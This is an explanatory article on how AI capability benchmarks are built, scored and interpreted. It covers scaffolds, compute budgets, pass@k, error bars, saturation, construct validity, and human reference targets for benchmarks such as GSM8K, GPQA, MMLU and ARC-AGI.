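# AI Benchmarks as Measures of Progress: What Scores Show and What They Miss

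## What a capability benchmark is

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to support claims about what an AI system can do. Most of the systems now tested are large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text, computer code or commands in response to requests. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers consult them when choosing one. Reuel points out in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk on evaluation, that the European Union's AI Act also names benchmarks as one basis for deciding whether a model carries systemic risk, a finding that brings its developer heavier duties.

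### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, divides a benchmark into the phenomenon to be measured, a task that stands in for it, and a metric. The benchmark's makers then add a claim about the result. The paper's worked example is GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

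GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, assembled 8,500 word problems, called items, that each take between two and eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one item, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the model must work out how many she sold altogether. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), contractors wrote the problems, other contractors solved them, and a problem was included only if the two answers agreed. OpenAI set aside 7,500 problems for training models and kept 1,000 for the test.

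The grader then decides whether an attempt succeeded. For GSM8K it is a program that compares the model's final answer with the answer key and accepts only an exact match. The program does not grade the working, so a model can reach the correct answer of 72 clips by faulty reasoning and still get the mark. Cobbe and colleagues found such false positives when they labelled solutions by their final answers. A coding benchmark can instead run the model's program against a set of tests, and a benchmark with open-ended questions may use a second language model as judge.

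The aggregate score is the percentage of test items that the model got right, with every item weighted equally. Two models that score 80% may have failed on quite different problems. The percentage also means little without a reference target, a level to compare it with. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that a bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem in their benchmark, so the target is a perfect score. They also estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, so the highest attainable score may be slightly below 100%. Other benchmarks use a human baseline, which is the score people achieved on the same items, or the score of an earlier model.

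Readers can go most wrong in interpreting the claim. Reuel's example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by specialists in those subjects. Anthropic listed its model Claude Opus 4.5 at 87% on GPQA under the label of graduate-level reasoning. One user might take that score as a sign that the model can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high school homework. How well the same score supports each of these interpretations depends on construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability in question.

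### What else goes into a score

A benchmark score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. On GSM8K, for example, Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator because arithmetic errors were common, while *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* tested models without one. The form of the answer also mattered. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a small model to give only the final answer, without intermediate steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

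Even a simple multiple-choice test can be run with different wordings of the prompt, the text that puts the question to the model. The research group Epoch AI found that four public programs for running GPQA each worded the instructions differently. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model's average ranged from 74% to 80% as the prompt and the randomness setting changed. That spread was not statistically significant on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the commonly used subset.

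Testing involves more conditions when the model acts as an agent, working through many steps by running commands and reading the results. An agent needs a scaffold (also called a "harness"), which is software that gives the model tools and takes it from one step to the next. Researchers disagree about how much this software matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks it often matters more than which leading model is used. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. The scores of the six leading models in the standard scaffold differed by at most 4.9 points.

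Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three widely used scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. They also reran the same model in the same scaffold, a control that most scaffold comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same one. On the remaining tasks, the data ruled out a gap of more than 5 points between scaffolds in eight of twelve comparisons. There were real exceptions in both directions. One scaffold trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model but led a rival by 14 points with another model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds and found that the choice of scaffold mainly affected cost.

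These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. The largest gaps that Zhang and colleagues cite, such as a fall from 68% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, come from comparing a coding scaffold with a generalist one, whereas Liu and Han compared three mature coding tools. A poor scaffold can evidently lower a score substantially. Among good scaffolds, the average difference is small, though it may be larger for a particular model.

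The computing budget is another condition, and evaluators usually count it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues allowed models between ten and a thousand times the usual budget and let them submit answers repeatedly. According to AISI's summary, *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, scores levelled off within the usual budget. Newer models generally gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a tight cap can make progress look slower than it is. But when *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared higher and lower settings for how long a model reasons,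 the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark.

Finally, a score can depend on who ran the test. Because of technical trouble, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for two of its models. Outside evaluators often reach a model through a hosting company, and Epoch AI found hosts that cut responses short or returned errors, which count as wrong answers if the evaluator does not catch them. Developers have an interest in reporting high scores, but there is little sign of inflation at least on GPQA, where the scores they reported for top models did not differ significantly from Epoch AI's own runs. GPQA has so few questions, however, that this check could easily miss a gap of two or three points.

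### One attempt or several

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators can score repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual estimate of pass@k. The evaluator runs the model n times on each item, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. For that item, pass@k is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways of picking b things out of a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt failed, so pass@k is the share with at least one success. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, estimated as C(c, k) / C(n, k),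 the share of groups in which every attempt succeeded. For both measures, the benchmark score is the average over all items.

Suppose a model attempts a problem ten times and succeeds five times. The ten attempts form 45 possible pairs. Both attempts failed in 10 pairs, so at least one succeeded in the other 35, and pass@2 is 35/45, or 78%. Both succeeded in 10 pairs, so pass^2 is 10/45, or 22%. With a single attempt, both measures are 50%.

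These scores can differ widely in practice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results from running one coding agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified. Its pass@1 was 34.4%, its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%, so a table could fairly list the agent as solving about half the tasks or fewer than one in six, depending on the metric.

The right measure for a purpose depends on whether someone can recognise a good attempt. On HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' set of 164 programming problems, their coding model Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Getting the benefit of a hundred attempts requires tests that pick out the working program. A further-trained version solved 77.5% of the problems when tests were used to choose among its attempts, but only 44.5% when the researchers chose the attempt to which the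 model gave the highest average probability. τ-bench is set in customer service, where no one can choose among attempts because each customer gets only one. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all of eight attempts.

### Sampling error

A benchmark's items are a sample of the questions its makers might have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies standard statistics to this uncertainty. When each item is either right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n independent items is √(p(1−p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score.

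If a model gets 150 of 200 items right, it scores 75%. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 81%. Suppose a second model scores 78% on the same test. If the analyst has only the two percentages, the standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points, and the interval around the 3-point lead runs from roughly −5 to +11. The second model may be better, but these scores are not enough to establish that.

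When models answer the same items, Miller recommends comparing their scores item by item, which gives a more precise estimate of the difference. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so part of the random variation from the choice of items cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the standard error of the difference in this example falls to about 3.0 points. The interval still includes zero, and it would take nearly 800 items for the interval around a 3-point lead to exclude it.

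Some of this error comes from the choice of items and some from chance in the model's answers. Running the test again reduces only the error from chance in the answers. Scores can vary noticeably between runs. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times on the same 500 tasks, its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The simple formula also fails when items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. In one real case, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one the formula gave. Only 16% of the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even a narrow interval doesn't rule out a wrong answer key or a poorly chosen set of tasks.

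### From ImageNet to MMLU

Shared test sets became the field's standard measure of progress because they let rival laboratories compare results on equal terms. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from 2009, established the format. From 2010 teams competed each year to classify the same unseen pictures, and a neural network's wide winning margin in 2012 persuaded much of the field to adopt neural networks. By the time the competition ended in 2017, the best systems made few errors, and most new models now score near the maximum. Language researchers adopted the format in 2018 with GLUE, which combined nine tests of English comprehension into one score. Models passed its human baseline in about a year, and a harder version, SuperGLUE, followed in 2019. MMLU, from 2020, used multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, from astronomy to international law. *Why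 it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, where guessing would yield 25%, and that GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Since 2024 leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which leaves little room for improvement, and companies have largely stopped reporting the score. Early in 2025 MMLU's lead author helped to produce a harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model at first scored 13.4%. By April 2026 the top score was 44.7%.

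MMLU ended up saturated, meaning that leading models score so close to the top of the benchmark that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest level observed so far. If the models cluster well below the ceiling, they call this stagnation, which a new method may still end. Matching a human baseline is different from saturation, since models can pass the baseline and still differ measurably from one another. Saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, provided the benchmark was a valid test of it, but the benchmark can no longer measure improvement. Benchmarks now saturate sooner than they used to. In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one of the group's researchers said that most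 benchmarks stay useful for months, and very good ones for a year or two.

### Capability, development activity and effects

Benchmarks measure capability, in the narrow sense of what a model can do on set tasks. People often also read the scores as evidence about development activity and the effects of AI in the world. Development activity is the work of building AI systems, including who or what writes the code, how researchers spend their time and where the computing power goes. Effects in the world include whether programmers finish sooner, whether patients get better treatment and whether firms hire fewer people.

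In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for the use of AI to carry out parts of AI research and development. They accept that rising benchmark scores indicate some progress towards such automation. But the benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out much of the research process, such as deciding which ideas are worth pursuing, and friction in real workplaces can keep a capable model from raising anyone's output. To measure how far automation has gone, they propose tracking other things, including how researchers divide their time, staff numbers and the share of research spending that goes to capital. To measure its effects, they would track, for instance, how often AI-introduced errors escape human review, or whether safety research speeds up as much as capabilities research.

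Capability, activity and effects can change separately. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's figure that AI generates half of the new code at Google. This figure measures activity and does not show that Google's engineers work twice as fast, because they may spend the time they save on checking the code. Even a gain in coding speed may do little for AI progress if experiments have to wait for computing power. Effects can also grow while capability stays the same, as when a company builds an existing model into a product that millions of people already use.

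## What measurement theory says a score can mean

AI researchers have borrowed their theory of what a test score can show from psychologists, who had long tried to measure attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and anxiety. Much of the theory goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, in which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called such an attribute a construct. They asked how anyone could defend the claim that a test measures a construct when there is no accepted standard to check it against. They wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

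*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Someone might conclude that the system can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Salaudeen and colleagues think the first conclusion is reasonable because the two kinds of problem use related techniques. The second needs far more evidence, since human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking.

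### Checking one claim

Suppose a company says that its model reasons well because it solves olympiad problems. Content validity depends on whether those problems fairly sample everything the claim covers. Cronbach and Meehl's method is to define the universe of possible items and sample from it systematically, which is manageable for olympiad problems but much harder for reasoning. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) draws on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. In this theory, reasoning includes continuing sequences, working through syllogisms and planning a search over many steps, and olympiad problems cover only part of that range.

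A test has criterion validity if its scores correlate with a separate measure that people already accept or care about. Psychologists call this predictive validity when the other measure comes later and concurrent validity when both come at about the same time. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who has job applicants manipulate blocks. The employer has no interest in blocks, but the scores may predict something that matters at work. Similarly, a university choosing a model to tutor its students could check whether models with higher olympiad scores later made fewer mistakes in coursework.

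*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out two further checks. Convergent validity requires that different methods of measuring the same ability give similar results, so a model with a high olympiad score should also do well when experts judge the quality of its arguments. Discriminant validity requires that a test's scores not correlate too strongly with measures of something else. If olympiad scores closely tracked the number of published solutions each model had memorised, they would be poor evidence of reasoning.

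Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a failed test is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with a similar task from a general mental test, so the results gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability. Campbell and Fiske concluded that every score reflects both the trait and the method used to test it.

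The same mixing can affect AI benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which applied both checks to 56 benchmarks, compared some of its model rankings with those from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. The average rank correlation was 0.25 on the four shared benchmarks where the model had to write a label that exactly matched the answer key, and 0.74 on the other ten. The likely cause of the lower correlation is that *Holistic Evaluation* put worked examples in its prompts, which affected how models formatted their answers. The comparison covered only three models, so the correlations are rough.

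Discriminant checks are especially hard to apply to language models because researchers disagree about how many separate abilities these models have. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method of evaluating AI, cites analyses that variously found one, two or three abilities. It attributes the disagreement partly to changes in which models researchers tested.

Salaudeen and colleagues also consider external validity, or whether a result holds in other settings, such as problems in a different format. Finally, they consider consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using the score. For example, developers who concentrate on olympiad problems may neglect other reasoning skills.

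### What gives "reasoning" a meaning

Cronbach and Meehl thought that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of laws that connect it to observations and to other constructs. Their example is temperature. People first judged heat by touch, and the expansion of mercury roughly agreed with what they felt. The thermometer then proved more consistent than touch and revealed neater regularities, such as stable melting points. Eventually kinetic theory explained the readings by the motion of particles. By then people trusted the thermometer over the sense of touch they had first used to check it. A benchmark could likewise become more trustworthy than the human judgements behind it, but it would need a similar body of theory and evidence.

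Salaudeen and colleagues say that language models have no such network yet. Many benchmark makers haven't taken even the first step, which is to define clearly what they mean to measure. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues report that about half the papers they reviewed lacked a clear definition.

Freiesleben would start with the human map and revise it as evidence comes in. He considers two alternatives. On the causal account, associated with the psychologist Denny Borsboom, a test is valid only if the attribute exists and causes differences in the scores. That is difficult to show for reasoning in a language model, because researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for much narrower behaviour, such as addition. The inferential account, from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, requires only that the evidence justify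 a particular interpretation and use of the score. Freiesleben objects that this does little to clarify what "reasoning" means.

Freiesleben's own proposal keeps the word close to its everyday meaning, but it relies on relationships between abilities that researchers found in people. In humans, for example, reasoning and working memory are correlated. If a model scored very high on one and very low on the other, the scores alone couldn't show whether the benchmark was faulty or the human relationship didn't hold for language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature.

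### Can a test set stand for general ability?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that some claims are too broad for any benchmark to support. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. After passing through the Carrot Room and other rooms, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Raji and colleagues think that measuring "general" ability with a benchmark is just as impossible as fitting everything into a museum. Any dataset is finite, and particular people built it for particular purposes from the material they could get. No dataset, however large, can therefore represent an ability that supposedly applies in every context.

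They support this with the history of two benchmarks. GLUE's makers presented their set of English comprehension tests as a measure of general language understanding. They informally surveyed colleagues, received about 30 proposed tasks, and chose among them partly by licensing and file format. The tests left out pragmatics, the way context changes what a sentence conveys. ImageNet's makers took its categories from a dictionary-like database that other researchers had built for another purpose. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and roughly 1% each from China and India. Yet in 2021 Microsoft called beating the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, "an important milestone toward general AI".

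A finite test, such as a school exam, can support conclusions about a very large population of tasks if its questions are a well-drawn sample of that population. For "general ability," however, nobody has defined the population to sample from.

Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for concrete, well-defined tasks. Defenders of broader benchmarks can reply that a test can predict results or rank models without representing an ability. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of olympiad scores that reliably predict accuracy on college linear algebra. People could use the scores to predict that accuracy even if they never agreed on whether the test measured reasoning or pattern recognition.

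There is good evidence, at least in image recognition, that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* draws on an experiment with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that resembles ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era models on ImageNot from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. But accuracy figures often change substantially, even between similar datasets. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, therefore find ImageNet better suited to claims about which model is better than to claims about how often a model will err elsewhere.

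Scores can also predict other scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a way to estimate a model's missing benchmark results from the ones already available. In tests on pairs of models where at least one score was an estimate, the method put the better model first 88% of the time on the median benchmark when the true scores were at least two points apart. That rose to 92% when the gap was at least five points. This can reduce testing, but predicting one benchmark from others is easier than predicting how well a model will do a job.

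The ImageNet evidence may not carry over fully to language models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Companies train their language models on different data, so one model may overtake another on olympiad problems just because it saw more of them in training. Even a stable ranking would not justify Microsoft's remark about general AI, since the best of several models may still lack most of the ability in question.

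### Ranks and distances

A ranking cannot show how much better one model is than another, or whether progress is speeding up. It is an ordinal scale, like the finishing places in a race, which give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. On an interval scale such as Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so a rise of ten degrees is the same increase in temperature wherever it starts. A benchmark percentage is an exact measure of the share of items solved, but it is usually only an ordinal measure of ability.

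Suppose four successive models score 50%, 70%, 85% and 95% on the same benchmark. A score p can also be expressed as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, p/(1−p).

| Model | Score | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | – | 0.00 | – |
| Second | 70% | 20 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Third | 85% | 15 | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| Fourth | 95% | 10 | 2.94 | 1.21 |

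Progress seems to be slowing when measured in percentage points and speeding up when measured in log-odds, although both scales rank the models the same way. One argument for log-odds is that they have no upper limit, whereas percentages stop at 100, so percentage gains must eventually shrink however fast models improve. The logistic model behind capability indexes also uses log-odds.

But log-odds also depend on which items the benchmark contains. If its makers had doubled its length by adding problems that none of the four models could solve, the scores would have been 25%, 35%, 42.5% and 47.5%, and the gains in log-odds would have been 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20. The models would then have seemed to be slowing down on both scales.

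Averaging ratings can even rank models in the wrong order. If a judge marks answers from 1 to 10 and gives one model two 6s and another a 3 and a 10, the second model has the higher average, 6.5 against 6. But the first model did better overall if the real difference in quality between a 3 and a 6 is larger than that between a 6 and a 10. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that averaging such ratings as if their steps were equal can reverse the apparent effects, and that collecting more data does not correct the error. The paper recommends a statistical model that estimates the spacing between marks, the difficulty of each item and the severity of each judge.

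### The Y-axis problem

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026), a February post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the point about units to charts of AI progress. It argues that most benchmarks are grab-bags of tasks whose scores can roughly rank models or show that one has passed a milestone. People go wrong when they read meaning into the slope of the line, because benchmark makers' choices about which tasks to include and how to weight them stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

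Her example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A model that solves half of them is not halfway to automating mathematics. If the next model gains 20 points, it has solved 60 more problems. That might reflect a broad improvement in mathematical ability, or one new skill that was enough to solve 60 similar problems. The only way to find out is to look at which problems the model solved, and that list is more informative than the score. Even the ranking can be doubtful, because some models solve fewer of the easier problems than other models do but more of the harder ones.

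Lizka has more confidence in scores with natural units, which correspond to a quantity in the world. Her examples include an agent's profits, how much faster people work with AI help, and the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. She also accepts units that belong to an activity, such as Elo ratings, which chess players use to estimate who will win. If a benchmark has neither kind of unit, she would trust it more if its makers had sampled tasks on a clear principle and checked the scores against results outside the test.

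A score can have a natural unit and still measure something other than the ability people have in mind. Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability* that Elo-style ratings have a real meaning, the chance of winning. If a student's chance of outscoring a classmate on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, those are equal steps on such a rating scale, but not necessarily in mathematical ability. Similarly, profits are measured in a constant unit, but an agent may earn more because its market grew rather than because it became more capable.

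### How large the faults are

None of these arguments shows how badly a given benchmark misleads. Lizka writes that she does not know how distorted existing benchmarks are. She has not checked systematically, but her impression is that scores on different benchmarks tend not to jump or level off at the same time, which would be surprising if the benchmarks all measured the same ability in even units.

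Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to estimate a test's degree of validity instead of declaring it valid or invalid, and they showed how data could put limits on that estimate. Their example is a test of creativity, defined as independent of knowledge. If its scores correlate at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% of the reliable variation in the scores (0.40 squared) is unrelated to creativity. If they correlate at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 36%. On this evidence, the test's validity lies between 36% and 84%. Setting similar limits for an olympiad benchmark would require the same models' results on independent reasoning tests and a measure of how many solutions they had memorised.

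## How reference targets are chosen

Some benchmark makers choose a reference target to find out whether models have mastered a task, others to find out whether a model could substitute for a person, and others only to find out whether it beats a recently released model. The choice of target limits what a developer can fairly claim when its model reaches it.

| Target | What a model that passes it has shown |
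|---|---|
| Perfect mark | It agrees with the answer key on every item |
| Average person | It outscores the mean or median of one panel, under that panel's conditions |
| Expert from another field | It can answer questions that able outsiders mostly get wrong |
| Expert in the field | It outscores particular specialists on questions with known answers |
| Competition medal line | It would have won a medal on one year's problems |
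| Previous best model | It outscores another model on these items |
| Unsolved problem | It produced, alone or with people, a result that nobody had before |
| Threshold in a safety policy | It meets a condition that its developer chose in advance |

Other benchmarks use the time people need for a task, or professionals' finished work, as reference targets. Some capability indexes place groups of people on the same scale as models.

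### Targets that need no human panel

A perfect score takes no effort to set as a target, and it suits tasks that a competent person should get right every time, such as GSM8K's arithmetic. However, its validity depends entirely on the answer key. MMLU contains errors, so a model that scored 100% on it would probably have matched some wrong answers, which would suggest that it had memorised them.

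The previous best model is a convenient target because its score already exists. Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI leaderboards, recorded that Claude Fable took first place on SimpleBench in June 2026, with 81.9% against 79.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. SimpleBench is a set of 213 trick questions about everyday situations, so the lead is worth about five answers, and another sample of questions might have reversed it. The comparison also doesn't show whether either model is any good. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, accepts earlier models' scores as a reference point, but it asks developers to explain why a human comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible.

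A medal cutoff compares a model with the people who entered a contest. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants have two 4.5-hour sessions to solve six problems, and about a twelfth of them win gold. In 2025 the gold cutoff was 35 points out of 42, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, level with that year's lowest-scoring gold medallists. The cutoff depends on how hard the problems are and how strong the entrants are, and six problems are a very small sample of mathematics.

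An unsolved problem has no human score to beat and no published solution that a model could have memorised. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing question about networks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced while working with Claude. Results like these are the strongest evidence that AI can sometimes do mathematics at the research frontier. But nobody can calculate a success rate from them without knowing how many other problems the models attempted. It is also hard to separate Claude's contribution from Alpöge's.

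A developer sets the threshold in a safety policy to determine when to take measures such as stronger safeguards. When a model passes the threshold, the developer is supposed to take those measures, whether or not the model is better than people at anything.

### Experts in and outside the field

For years the best-known human score in AI was an error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet, and it came from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015) describes the test. An annotator practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 from the test set, choosing up to five of 1,000 categories for each. An answer counted as correct if any of the five matched the answer key. A second annotator, who had practised less, labelled 258 pictures and got 12.0% wrong.

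In early 2015 researchers at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet and announced that they had surpassed human-level performance. Their error rate was 0.16 points below the first annotator's 5.1%, a figure with a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way from sampling alone. The winner of the 2014 competition already had a comfortably lower error rate than the second annotator. Much of the difficulty also came from the categories, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a person with perfect sight could make errors simply by not knowing the breeds. The Microsoft researchers themselves cautioned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

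*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes testing questions on contractors who held doctorates or were working towards them. Specialists in a question's subject tried to answer it, and so did specialists in other subjects, who could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on a question on average. CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores of about 65% for the first group and 34% for the second, compared with 25% for guessing. Gemini 3 Pro led the site's list in April 2026 with 91.9%.

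The outsiders' low score shows that the answers are hard to look up, so a model that scores well above 34% is doing something that a capable graduate with a search engine mostly could not. The specialists' 65% is a less exact target than it seems, because it rises to 74% if one discounts clear mistakes that the specialists recognised afterwards.

CodeSOTA also sets the 65% specialist score beside model scores on GPQA Diamond, although that figure comes from the larger question pool from which Diamond was selected. GPQA's makers chose questions that specialists had answered correctly and most outsiders had not, which inflates the original specialists' scores on Diamond. In 2024, OpenAI recruited new specialists to take Diamond, and they scored about 70%. That makes the leading model's advantage closer to 22 points than 27, which is still large. It supports the claim that the model is more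 reliable than a typical doctoral-level specialist on multiple-choice questions in the specialist's own subject, though such questions are a small part of specialists' work.

### The ARC-AGI panels

The foundation that runs the ARC-AGI series uses ordinary people as its target and selects puzzles they do well on. Its report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), gives the design aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. In the first two versions of the series, a puzzle shows a few coloured grids that change according to an unstated rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid.

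*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes a panel of 407 people who took part in 515 sessions. They worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes and received $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task they got right. Their occupations and their experience with programming and puzzles varied widely. The researchers counted any task that someone viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so a task skipped soon after that would count as a failure.

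The series' website puts average human performance on ARC-AGI-2 at 60%, but the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that it is unclear which set of tasks this figure covers. Models now score far above 60%. According to Faisal, four teams passed the competition's 85% target in 2026, and a system built by Yi-Chia Chen reached 91.25% on the private test set. The previous year's winner scored 24.03%.

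ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games that come without instructions or a stated goal. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game they saw and did not know that the study was related to AI. *VISTA* (2026) gives the panel size as 486 and the time limit as 30 minutes per game.

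ARC Prize describes the benchmark as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize revised or dropped games that proved too hard. In its published results for 25 of the games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended in a complete solution. All ten players finished one game, while only two of fourteen finished another.

The scoring rule uses another human target, which is the median number of actions among the players who completed each level of a game. This leaves out people who got stuck on the level, so the target is harder to meet than the median for all players would be. A model earns 100% overall if it completes every level in no more actions than that level's median. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the target, but found that one lucky early choice could set the standard for a level.

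Models reached this target within months. At the launch, every leading model scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score was still 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% in a second one that let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next. In the second scaffold, at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. By December, Faisal reports, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% in the second scaffold and 70.3% in the standard one, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

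ARC Prize does not conclude that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of what people do. It had warned at the launch that a top score would not prove a model was AGI, and it is already building a fourth version, about inventing new ideas. Replacing each target once models reach it is a good way to find abilities they still lack, but it also means that passing the current target can't settle whether a model learns as people do, which is the question the series is meant to answer.

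### Panels of nine and twenty

SimpleBench's makers report on its website a human baseline of 83.7%, based on "our small sample of nine participants". Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, a guide to the benchmark, calls the figure provisional. According to *SimpleBench* (2026), by the software company Tabbit, the nine were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 randomly drawn questions. An early version of the SimpleBench site, from September 2024, put the human level at over 90%.

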